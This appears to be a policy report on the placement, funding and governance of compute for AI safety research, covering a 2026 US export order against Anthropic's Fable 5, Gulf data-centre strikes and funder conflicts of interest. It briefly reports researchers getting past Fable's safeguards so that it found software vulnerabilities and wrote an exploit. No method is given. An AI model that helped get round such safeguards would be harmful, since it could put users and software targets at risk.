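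The chips' location still matters in some countries. Exports of advanced chips to about 40 countries already needed a licence, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and the new rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. In those five, organisations headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. An American nonprofit could therefore put its own chips in Singapore without a licence, while a Singaporean nonprofit would have to apply for one.

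The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power wasn't an export, because the customer receives no hardware, software or technology. It then supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it authority over remote access. Congress hasn't passed the bill, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out, so a court might strike down part of the rule.

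Chip controls also work more slowly than controls on access to models, which can take effect within hours. An American official can block next year's delivery to a Swiss data centre but can't switch off the machines already there, and a group could keep using them for years.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and went only to the partners in Project Glasswing. That Friday, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about the two models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

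Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, the company cut off everyone, including Americans. Willison (2026), who had been sending Fable a test message about every minute, lost access at 9:59pm, a little over four and a half hours after the letter arrived. The error message directed users to Claude Opus 4.8, which remained available throughout, as did Anthropic's other models.

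The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had got past some of Fable's safeguards and prompted it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion, but if it is right, other models still had the ability that worried the government after the order withdrew Fable.

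Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. A member of Congress had asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had complained to the White House. Kessler wouldn't confirm or deny the report but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global (2026).

### The legal basis

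The order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited both a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a regulation covering exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

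Neither fits well. The military-intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. BIS had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet isn't an export if the customer doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code.

Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The rule covers a doctoral student in Boston on a visa but not a permanent resident. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on the idea that a model releases technology when it answers a prompt, because the user never sees its weights, architecture or source code.

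The government's most plausible reply is that rivals can use a model's answers for distillation. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the deemed export rule doesn't cover that version. If the chance of laborious reconstruction doesn't make sharing that version a controlled release, it is hard to see why the chance of distillation should make sharing a model's answers one.

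On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company that had used Fable and has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The government lifted the controls a week later, before any court had restored access. Even a legally weak order can stop a research group's work for as long as the developer obeys it.

### How access came back

On 26 June the Commerce Department sent a second letter, which let certain trusted partners use Mythos again, but Fable remained unavailable. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, counts more than 100 American companies and federal agencies among these partners. The exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic.

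The government lifted the controls on the evening of 30 June, 18 days after Anthropic withdrew the models, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos returned to its American users first, while Anthropic kept negotiating over the remaining partners in the United States and abroad.

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked more harmless coding and debugging requests than before, so safety researchers got back a slightly less useful model. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to new models that matter for national security, share information about misuse quickly, and set aside staff and a significant amount of compute for government testing.

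Nothing prevents another such order. Kessler said that "is informed" letters don't need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence decisions do. Kessler added that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate before release. Other developers are exposed too. On the day of the second letter, OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

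### Which placements would have kept working

The table applies the order to the main arrangements a safety group might have had that month.

| Placement | Access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | What still worked |
|---|---|---|
| British group, British host, Claude through the API | None until 1 July | Its chips, Opus 4.8, open-weight models |
| Group of US citizens renting chips in Texas | None until 1 July | The same |
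| American organisation on the trusted list | Mythos from 26 June, foreign staff included | The same |
| Foreign national working inside Anthropic | Barred until the exemption of 26 June | Anthropic's other models |
| Any group that used only open-weight models | Not needed | Everything |

The location of the chips made no difference to any of these groups. Those using Fable for research labour could move to Opus 4.8 or an open-weight model and accept somewhat worse results, but those studying Fable itself had to stop, whether they were in Texas or London.

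Switching models takes some preparation. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to find every tool that called the suspended models, including tools that move to the newest version automatically, and to record which substitute they used. Researchers also need that record to interpret their results. If one model labelled half of a set of transcripts and another labelled the rest, a difference between the halves may come from the models rather than the transcripts.

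Foreign groups would probably do worse under a second order. Anthropic cut off Americans only because it couldn't tell which users were American. A developer that had since learned to verify nationality could keep serving US citizens and permanent residents and exclude everyone else. The London group would lose its access while the Texas group kept it, and a university lab in Boston might have to withhold access from some of its staff.

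Secure environments would be even harder to place abroad. A site that held a closed model's encrypted weights for outside researchers would have a copy of the technology itself, and according to Harvard Law Review, access to weights probably does count as a release. The US government would therefore have much firmer legal grounds for blocking such a site in Switzerland than for blocking a Swiss API account. Published open weights carry less legal risk because the export regulations generally don't apply to software and technology that anyone can obtain.

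### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres

A site abroad can also be in more physical danger. On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A nearby explosion damaged a third, in Bahrain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon, and the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, judged this to be the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider.

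The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire suppression systems did further damage. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) explains why Amazon's usual precautions weren't enough. Guards, fences and cameras keep out intruders but can't stop a drone. Each Amazon region also has at least three zones, which are separate groups of data centres within 100 kilometres of one another. If one data centre fails, others in the same zone take over, but in the Emirates the attack put two of the three zones out of action on the first day.

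After the damage to one zone in Bahrain in March, Amazon began advising customers there to move. Most had done so by April, when disruption to a second zone made the whole region unavailable. In September Amazon announced that it couldn't restore the Bahrain region or one of the three zones in the Emirates. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that Amazon had "exhausted every option" for recovering data that customers had kept only in Bahrain. The National's *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network* (2026) adds that Amazon expected to give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

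Customers in Bahrain thus had roughly a month to get their data out. At one gigabit per second, a research cluster could have copied about 320 terabytes in that time, well under half of what the CAIS cluster can store. A copy in another zone of the same region wouldn't have helped. Any group with machines in the Gulf needs to keep a current copy of its data in another part of the world.

The attacks have changed the region's plans. The Emirates had intended to build a 5-gigawatt AI campus with American partners on a single site in Abu Dhabi. In April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening the campus's first phase, Stargate UAE, and showing its location on a map. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports that six people familiar with the project told Reuters that officials were revising the plan. Four of them said the campus would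 probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials are also considering air defences and some underground buildings. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned.

### Britain, the EU, Switzerland, Canada and the Gulf

| Location | Power | US licence for advanced chips | Law and politics | Physical security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Expensive, with long waits for large connections | Not for ordinary customers | Independent courts; AI bodies reorganised often | Low risk of attack |
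| EU | Varies by country; scarce around Dublin and Amsterdam | Not for ordinary customers | EU-wide AI law with an exemption for research; national governments vary | Low in the west, higher near Russia |
| Switzerland | Mostly hydroelectric and nuclear | Not for ordinary customers | Independent courts; coalition governments change slowly | Low risk of attack |
| Canada | Cheap hydroelectricity in some provinces | Not for ordinary customers | Independent courts; economy tied closely to the US | Low risk of attack |
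| Gulf states | Plentiful, and large sites can start quickly | Required | Ruling families control the state and some of the hosts | Iran attacked data centres in 2026 |

Power matters less to a safety group than to a developer. For a large data centre, the most important factor is how soon it can get a power connection. Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt site in the United States more than $500 million over its life, so a company should be willing to pay double American power prices to open a year sooner. This gives the Gulf an advantage for projects of this size.

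A cluster of 256 chips draws perhaps 360 kilowatts, including cooling, and an existing data centre can often supply that without a new connection. Cheaper electricity alone also isn't enough reason to choose Quebec over London. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, an extra 10 cents per kilowatt-hour adds 14 cents to the cost of a GPU-hour, about 5% of the October rental price.

Access to American chips depends on how the US government views each country, which can change. President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, of January 2025, would have given 18 countries almost unrestricted access. The list included Britain, Canada and ten EU members, but not Switzerland or the rest of the EU. The government never enforced the rule, and the November 2026 regulation formally removed it. Still, Swiss neutrality might not be an advantage if a similar list came back.

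The supply of compute in the Gulf is the most openly political. To get Nvidia's chips, the United Arab Emirates agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in data centres in the United States. The agreement makes Emirati hosts depend on good relations between the Emirati and US governments. It could also make them reluctant to let a tenant run Chinese open-weight models, which are a safety group's strongest fallback.

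The Gulf compares worst on legal protection. The Emirati president's brother, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, is the national security adviser and controls G42. If G42 suspended a safety group that had criticised one of its American partners, the group would be complaining to a state whose national security adviser controls the company. In Britain, Canada, Switzerland and most of the EU, the group could take its host to an independent court. The court might award damages or enforce the contract against a local company, but it couldn't make BIS withdraw an order to an American one.

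In the safer locations, political stability affects public funding more than access to rented chips. When the British government broke up a department in July 2026, a group that pays a private host kept its machines, while one that depended on a ministerial programme had to deal with new officials. Switzerland looks the most politically stable. Canada's main weakness is its closeness to the United States, since a Canadian government in a trade dispute would have good reasons not to defend a small research group against an American demand.

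On present evidence, the Gulf is a poor place for a safety group to keep its only copy of anything, and the choice among the other four should depend mostly on the operator and on where the staff already live.

### Whether foreign compute brings leverage

Some advocates of foreign compute think that, besides protecting the groups that use it, it could help middle powers influence how frontier AI develops. Middle powers are countries with advanced economies but far fewer AI resources than the United States or China. Versions of this case appear in work by The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, and in an Oxford blueprint for AI development by several countries. Countries that pool their compute would have something to bargain with. They would also be safer from being cut off, because the United States would lose more by cutting off a dozen allies than one.

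*Programmable Sovereignty*, published by the Portulans Institute, accepts that only the United States and China can currently afford to control everything from chips to models. It makes the more limited argument that other countries should hold the minimum they need, above all pooled compute, to make their AI rules credible and their dependence reversible. Otherwise, whoever controls the compute and the models can ignore those rules when they matter most.

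Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues instead that middle powers have little influence on American AI development. The June order is good evidence for this. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before release, which is about as close a relationship as any foreign government has with an American developer. British users still lost access that Friday along with everyone else. Anthropic and the US government negotiated the return of the models between themselves, and American organisations regained access first.

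The amounts of compute also support Leicht's argument. Isambard-AI, JUPITER and the 10,000 chips Switzerland planned for its universities add up to about 39,000 chips, or 3% of what Anthropic alone was using at the end of 2025. An American developer wouldn't change its plans to gain or keep access to these chips. Even the Emirates, with one of the largest projects outside the United States, had to make concessions to get their chips. The Netherlands probably has more influence through ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, than any European country could get from a supercomputer.

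The argument that countries are safer as a group is stronger than the argument from leverage, but it depends on them acting together. The order applied to every foreign country at once, and the allies' shared interest didn't prevent it. If several governments had agreed beforehand to respond jointly, Washington might have been more careful, but they would have had to maintain that agreement through elections and trade disputes.

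These objections don't defeat the case for a fallback, because a fallback doesn't require the US government or American AI developers to change course. Pooled compute in friendly countries could keep open-weight research going if American suppliers withdrew, and it could let a European institute check a developer's claims about models the institute can download. Foreign compute is therefore worth buying as insurance for research, in the amount needed to run the experiments a funder has to protect. A grant meant to give Europe influence over what OpenAI trains next would need a different justification.

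A small group can get some of this protection at little cost. It can store its code, data and a capable open-weight model with a backup host in Britain, Canada, Switzerland or the EU that has no American parent company. It can then rent a few chips there for a day every few months to check that its experiments still run. If most of the group's work is in Europe, the backup host should be on another continent.

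## Deciding who controls the research

A research group with chips in Texas and a backup host in Zurich can keep working if it loses either one, but it may still run only the experiments its funder approves. Control over research consists of six powers, and the holder of any of them can be far from the machines. Transluce's pilot at OpenAI shows how one party can hold these powers together even when the evaluator writes its own report.

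| Power | What the holder can do | Who holds it in Transluce's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paying | Set the size of the project | OpenAI for compute, Transluce for the rest |
| Hosting | Watch the work, slow it or shut it off | OpenAI |
| Choosing projects | Rule out a question before anyone studies it | Both agreed the scope; OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
| Seeing results early | Prepare a reply or press for changes | OpenAI, so that it can ask for redactions |
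| Approving publication | Delay or remove findings | Transluce, except for redactions, delays and results on internal models |
| Ending support | Stop the work or decline to renew it | OpenAI, after six weeks |

Most of these powers do little harm on their own. A funder has to decide how much to spend, and a host has to be able to stop someone attacking its network. The risk is greater when one party can combine them. In the late 1980s the maker of Synthroid, a thyroid drug, paid Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco, to compare it with cheaper versions. The contract required the company's written consent to publish. Dong found that the drugs were equivalent, and a leading medical journal accepted the paper. In 1995 Boots, which owned the drug by then, refused consent. Boots had seen the data early enough for its own staff to publish a critique of the study, and Dong's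 paper didn't appear until 1997.

A funder can have the same effect without a veto. If it reads a group's draft in May and decides on renewal in June, the group has a good reason to soften the draft, and nobody outside will see the earlier version. The pressure is greatest on a group with one large donor. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 newsletter article, Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. In November 2025 Coefficient Giving gave it $36 million, about 12 times its 2024 spending. There is no sign that the drop in revenue was a punishment, since large grants often arrive in a single year, but one donor's decision could have closed Redwood.

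### Who pays METR

METR has gone further than most evaluators to avoid being funded by developers. It has never accepted money from AI companies, and it now refuses gifts from frontier developers' employees too. The main donors it lists include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation. The UK's AI Security Institute also supports it, and it earns some income from a small contract with the European AI Office.

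That second rule used to be looser. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, once wrote that METR was open to donations from developers' staff, as long as none came from senior decision-makers and they made up less than half of its funding. By March 2026, METR had told Transformer, for *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, that it turned down donations from company executives and from anyone it worked with directly on major risk decisions, and that in practice it was stricter still. The rule is harder to apply to money from pooled funds, which METR also accepts, because METR would need the funds' managers to keep any donations from developers' employees separate.

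Refusing this money hasn't left METR short of funds. It announced $71 million of new commitments over about six months of 2026, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Protos annualises that to $142 million, which probably overstates METR's income, because donors often spread a commitment over several years. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Barnes has said METR still struggles to hire enough researchers, so it lacks people more than money.

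METR could also afford to pay for many of the tokens it now gets free. A tenth of the $71 million would buy about 140 billion output tokens from GPT-6 Astra at the list price, though METR doesn't publish how many tokens it uses. It can't buy access to unreleased models, but paying for the models on general sale would make it less dependent on free access that developers could withdraw.

Outsiders can only partly check who funds METR. Its donor list gives no amounts and ends with "many others", and METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sorts subjects including funding and relationships with developers into six levels of secrecy. Some donors reasonably want privacy, but an evaluator whose value depends on its independence should at least publish what share of its income comes from each large donor.

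Other groups have chosen differently. Epoch AI gets most of its money from grants and donations but also takes some from large AI companies such as Google (*Support us*). It built a mathematics benchmark with OpenAI's money and didn't reveal OpenAI's role until December 2024, after mathematicians had written the problems. Epoch AI later admitted that it should have been more open with the mathematicians. Transformer found no published policy on gifts from developers' staff at the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

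### The money coming from Anthropic

Those missing policies will matter more as Anthropic's staff begin to sell shares. Fortune (2026) reported in January that all seven co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer valued the pledges at $37.8 billion when the company was worth $380 billion, assuming each founder owned about 1.8%. At the offer price in November, the same shares would be worth roughly $110 billion.

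More money will come from Anthropic's employees and from the company. About half of the employees have pledged shares to charity under a company matching program, according to AP's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new ‘public benefit’ fund* (2026). The company's new public benefit fund would hold about $55 billion at the offer price, and Anthropic says that about 20% of its shares will go to the public good in total. But the fund is a limited liability company, not a foundation. In Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026), Steven Dean, a law professor at Boston University, says that the fund doesn't have to give anything away and that Anthropic could take the money back. A safety group that relied on the fund would depend on a developer much as it would if it relied on that developer's chips.

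Gifts from individuals are less of a threat, since the founders don't all have to agree and can't take back what they gave. They are still awkward, because Anthropic's safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on that policy, has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing.

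Much of the money will probably pass through Coefficient Giving, whose co-founder Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. When Smith (2026) asked about Coefficient's image as the "Anthropic Foundation" in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, rejected the label and said Coefficient had no personal stake in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. Its income so far supports his answer. In 2025 it directed more than $1 billion, of which a little over $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

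### Funders that own AI shares

In a September 2026 post that drew nearly five million views, the newsletter writer Kevin Bass alleged that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares finance Good Ventures and Coefficient, and that these support METR. He alleged that METR then gives Anthropic favourable reviews, and that these raise the value of the shares. Protos reported the allegation but didn't check it.

The funders' statements confirm part of it. Moskovitz replied, "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit." Berger added that the shares had not gone to Coefficient itself. That distinction is legally correct, but Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* notes that Good Ventures has no staff of its own and works closely with Coefficient.

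The size of the holding is harder to determine. Forbes valued it at $500 million in November 2025 and later put it at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic, or up to about $8.8 billion at the offer price. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing shows $10.1 billion in assets and lists hundreds of public stocks, but it groups private investments into broad categories, so Anthropic doesn't appear.

The last link is the weakest. METR's list names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient, though the list isn't complete. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million from Coefficient in 2022 and that METR has since deliberately diversified its funding.

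Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is a better-documented connection. He led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and also backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations METR names as a source of money. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, Tallinn said that his aim had been to "displace money that doesn't care" and that the plan had failed. He has since described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety, and has accepted that it is fair to criticise this. None of these statements includes the current size of his stake in Anthropic.

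Putting shares in a foundation removes the owner's personal profit but leaves the foundation with an interest in the price. If its stake were worth $8.8 billion, a 1% fall in Anthropic's shares would reduce its future grants by $88 million, more than all of METR's new commitments. A larger fall would hurt its grantees' budgets directly. The public summary of Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* doesn't address this, because it covers team members and doesn't mention what the funders own. The policy requires staff who investigate grants to list their relationships and financial interests at least once a year, and it bans trading in certain companies' shares. The legal team can also bring in an independent reviewer or remove someone from a decision.

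Evaluators can have social as well as financial ties to developers. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR could not meet the legal standard of independence for accountants, who can't audit people they have lived with or dated. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to developers' employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. This objection is correct and would apply to any evaluator without legal powers, however it was funded.

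The best reply to Bass is that METR criticised Anthropic's risk report only weeks before the company sold shares to the public. SaferAI, a nonprofit whose main funder is Tallinn, rates developers. It consistently ranks Anthropic first but has marked it down three times. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, which is highly critical of these arrangements, found no evidence that Karnofsky's job at Anthropic had influenced Coefficient's grants.

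Those replies answer an accusation of bribery. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more plausibly that donors who share an employer, friends and advisers will tend to fund the same kinds of watchdog without anyone planning it. The essay concedes that governments and older foundations are starting to provide other money. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund the group in order to serve Anthropic's interests, but Coefficient may think protest is a poor use of money. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without knowing what else Coefficient rejected and why.

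There is little evidence that funders have changed a finding, and too little to judge whether they have kept some questions from being studied. A funder that owns shares in AI companies should publish the size of each holding and let people with no stake choose the grants that concern those companies.

### The Health Effects Institute

American car makers and their regulator had a similar problem in the late 1970s. A 1977 law required the manufacturers to test the health effects of their emissions. According to the Health Effects Institute's *Building Trusted Science To Inform Often Controversial Decisions*, the companies and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) got on badly and produced rival studies that did little to advance understanding. The head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives agreed to jointly fund a nonprofit that neither side would run, and it opened in 1980.

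The institute gets half of its core funds from the EPA and half from 28 companies that make or sell vehicles and engines, according to the agency's grant records. A committee of outside scientists chooses and oversees the studies. A second committee, which has no part in choosing them, reviews each study's results and publishes a commentary alongside the results. The institute publishes both positive and negative results, and the sponsors can't block publication.

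Congress had its auditors examine the arrangement within six years. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986) covers the institute's controls, the quality of its research and its cost. The EPA has kept paying, and awarded the institute $25 million for 2015 to 2020. EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) praises the results as impartial and timely, but a sponsor's praise is weak evidence. A dispute in the late 1990s is a better test. Two large studies had linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths, and the EPA used them to justify stricter limits. Industry groups demanded the raw data, which the researchers had promised to keep confidential. The institute chose a new team, led by Daniel Krewski, to reanalyse the data. In 2000 the team confirmed the main findings, although it also found a link between deaths and sulphur dioxide. Companies supplied half of the institute's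 core budget, so they helped to pay for research that supported tighter rules.

Three features would work for safety research: funders with opposed interests, who can balance one another; a rule that the people who choose a study don't judge its results; and a promise, made before anyone knows the results, to publish everything.

The financial balance would be harder to reproduce. Each of the 28 companies supplies on average less than 2% of the institute's core budget, so losing one has little effect. If the five largest AI developers supplied half of a safety institute's budget, each would supply an average of 10%. The law also required car makers to pay for health research whether or not they joined, whereas an American AI developer could leave and save the money. The kind of political change that stopped CAISI from publishing could threaten the government's half. The institute would also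 depend on developers for access to unreleased models, whereas anyone can buy a car and measure its exhaust.

### Time on shared telescopes

Astronomers have decades of experience in sharing equipment that few of them could afford alone. The Hubble Space Telescope is quite a good example of how to divide control. NASA pays for it, the Space Telescope Science Institute in Baltimore runs it, and panels of outside astronomers rank the proposals. Successful applicants don't need NASA's approval for their papers, and they have the data to themselves for normally no more than a year before it enters a public archive.

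In 2018 the institute began hiding applicants' names from the panels. It received 489 proposals that year and accepted 40. The success rate was 8.7% for women's proposals and 8.0% for men's, after many years in which men had done better. One round doesn't prove that anonymity caused the change, but hiding names is easy and makes it harder for panels to reward a famous laboratory for its name.

The director can also allocate up to a tenth of Hubble's time without asking the panels. In 1995 the director, Robert Williams, used some of this time to observe an apparently empty patch of sky for ten days, although several eminent astronomers expected the telescope to see very little. The image contained about 3,000 galaxies and became one of Hubble's best-known results. This is a single success, and people remember it better than the discretionary observations that found nothing. Still, a panel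 that needed broad agreement might never have approved it.

Like GPU-hours, telescope time is scarce, easy to count and wasted if nobody uses it. Since 2015, the Gemini Observatory has reduced the wait for it by accepting short proposals every month and having applicants review one another's, much as UKRI does for Isambard-AI.

Astronomers have an easier task in other respects. Their panels rarely have to decide whether to approve work that could embarrass a sponsor, and a better picture of a galaxy doesn't help anyone build a weapon. Safety research is also a small enough field that a reviewer can tell who wrote many of the proposals from the method alone.

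### Designing an allocation body

Suppose a funder rents 256 chips for outside researchers, which would cost about $6.1 million a year at the October price. The funder could divide the 2.24 million GPU-hours like this:

| Purpose | Share | GPU-hours | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main competition | 75% | 1,682,000 | Scoring panel, with a lottery in the middle |
| Short requests, answered monthly | 10% | 224,000 | Applicants reviewing one another |
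| Unpopular work | 10% | 224,000 | One member at a time |
| Successful appeals and overruns | 5% | 112,000 | Appeals panel |

The members should be chosen first, because everything else depends on them. Nine would be enough, including safety researchers, a statistician, a security specialist and two or three scientists from other fields. The funder can help appoint the first group but should have no vote, and existing members should choose later ones from public nominations. Each member should serve a single three-year term, so that nobody has to please a funder to stay on.

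Finding nine people without ties to developers will be difficult. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* describes a series of economists and philosophers leaving universities for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and notes that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times what such professors typically earn. A member who hopes for such a job has a conflict of interest even before receiving any money from a developer. The body should pay its members properly, recruit outside the United States, and especially outside San Francisco, and require anyone who starts discussing a job with a developer to stop voting on projects that concern that developer.

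University rules are a good starting point for the rest of the conflict policy. MIT (2017) adds up everything a researcher gets from a single source, including pay, sponsored travel and shares, so that a large total can't be hidden in several small payments. An allocation body should apply the same rule to its members and publish the results. Shares in a rival company also create a conflict, since a member who owns part of OpenAI gains from a damaging study of Anthropic. For personal relationships, a more realistic rule is that members declare close friends, partners and recent housemates, and leave the room when the panel discusses those people's employers. Applying an accountant's standard to these relationships might leave nobody qualified to serve.

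Reviewers should score each proposal without seeing the applicants' names, before anyone checks whether the team can carry it out. They should ask whether the result would be useful whichever way it came out, whether the method can answer the question, and why the work needs so much compute, but not whether it fits the funder's strategy. Small differences in score mean very little. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS sent 166 papers to two separate committees, and more than half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. So the body should fund the clearly strong proposals, reject the clearly weak ones and draw lots among the rest.

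Members could take turns allocating the tenth of the compute reserved for unpopular proposals. Each would choose from proposals that at least one reviewer rated highly and another rated poorly, because average scores are the wrong test for this share. The share is enough for about 15 training runs of the 7-billion-parameter model described earlier. Some of it should go to repeating earlier experiments and to studies that could embarrass the body's funders, which a cautious panel is especially likely to turn down.

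Appeals need narrow grounds, or every rejected applicant will appeal. An applicant should be able to object that a reviewer had a conflict of interest, that the panel misread a plain fact or that it broke its own rules, but not that it gave the wrong score. Three people who don't sit on the main panel could decide each appeal within two weeks. Setting compute hours aside would let successful appellants start at once, since the next round might be too late. The same three people should hear complaints from anyone whose project the host or the funder wants to stop. Except in an emergency, the project should keep its chips until they have decided.

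The award letter should set the terms for publication before the work starts. Neither the funder nor the host should approve papers, and neither should see results before the public does. If a team finds a way round a developer's safeguards, it can give the developer 30 days to fix the problem, after which it can publish without further permission. Every team should also have to post a short account of its results within a year of finishing, even when an experiment found nothing.

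Some safety research could help people build dangerous systems. A better test of whether models can do AI research may also be a better way to train them to do it, and a study of how to remove safeguards can show others how to remove them. A separate panel, with specialists in biology, computer security and AI training, should review such proposals before they are scored and the results before they are published. It could approve a project, require it to run on a more secure machine, delay publication of sensitive details, or reject it.

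Only this panel could block publication, so a funder or developer would put pressure on it. Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence showed that an outsider can't easily tell whether a safety argument is sincere or just convenient. The panel should exclude anyone with a stake in the company concerned, give written reasons, consider only what a reader could do with the information, and review each restriction after six months. It should also publish the number of projects it has restricted, even when it can't describe them.

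All of this would be excessive for a funder with 34 chips. It could get most of the benefit by having three outside reviewers rank the proposals, publishing the reviewers' conflicts of interest, and putting the publication terms in the award letter. Groups can also share an allocation body while keeping their chips at different hosts.

### Signs that a funder or host has taken control

Rules can remain formally in place after the people they were meant to restrain have found ways around them. Outsiders can look for several signs of this if the body publishes a register of projects when it makes its awards.

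| Sign | Where to look | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Projects end without results | Compare the register with published work two years later | The team moved on or the experiment failed |
| Almost every published result is positive | Papers and final reports | Journals prefer positive results |
| Few projects examine the funder's companies | Approved and rejected proposals by subject | Few people applied to do so |
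| Support ends soon after an unwelcome finding | Dates of grants and papers | The grant was due to end |
| Members leave for the companies they judged | Members' later jobs | The field is small and developers pay well |
| One donor supplies most of the income | Tax filings and annual reports | The organisation is new |

Checking for the third sign requires data on many proposals. Suppose a body approves 30% of all proposals but none of the ten that would examine a company in which its main funder owns shares. If those ten were as good as the others, the chance of rejecting all ten by luck would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. With only five such proposals, the chance would be 17%, which is weak evidence of bias. The body therefore has to publish the number and subjects of rejected proposals for several years, without naming the applicants. Outsiders could not run this check on the Alignment Project,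 because it keeps its funders' scores private.

The test also misses researchers who never apply because they assume a funder would refuse them. Someone the funder doesn't choose could run an anonymous survey every year or two, asking researchers which projects they had dropped or toned down, and why.

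## Comparing placements and testing a combination

An allocation body that protects a project from its funder can still lose the chips the project runs on. The table rates how exposed each placement is to the four dependences.

| Placement | Developer politics | Government agendas | Loss of model access | Market shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a developer | High: the developer picks the researchers and can end their stay | Medium: an order can bar foreign staff overnight | Low during the stay, but access ends with it | Low: the developer buys the chips, though its customers may get them first |
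| Rented | Medium: the largest hosts own shares in developers | Low: officials don't choose the projects, though they can order a host to drop a customer | High for closed models, none for downloaded ones | High: rents can rise or chips run out at every renewal |
| Owned, in a rented building | Low: a developer has no chips to withdraw | Low: officials don't choose the projects and would need legal grounds to seize the machines | High for closed models, none for downloaded ones | Medium: rents don't matter, but replacement chips may cost more |
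| Government | Low: a public body runs the chips, though developers help fund some programmes | High: officials choose the subjects and can pause a project | High for closed models, none for downloaded ones | Low: the hours are free, but they end on a fixed date |
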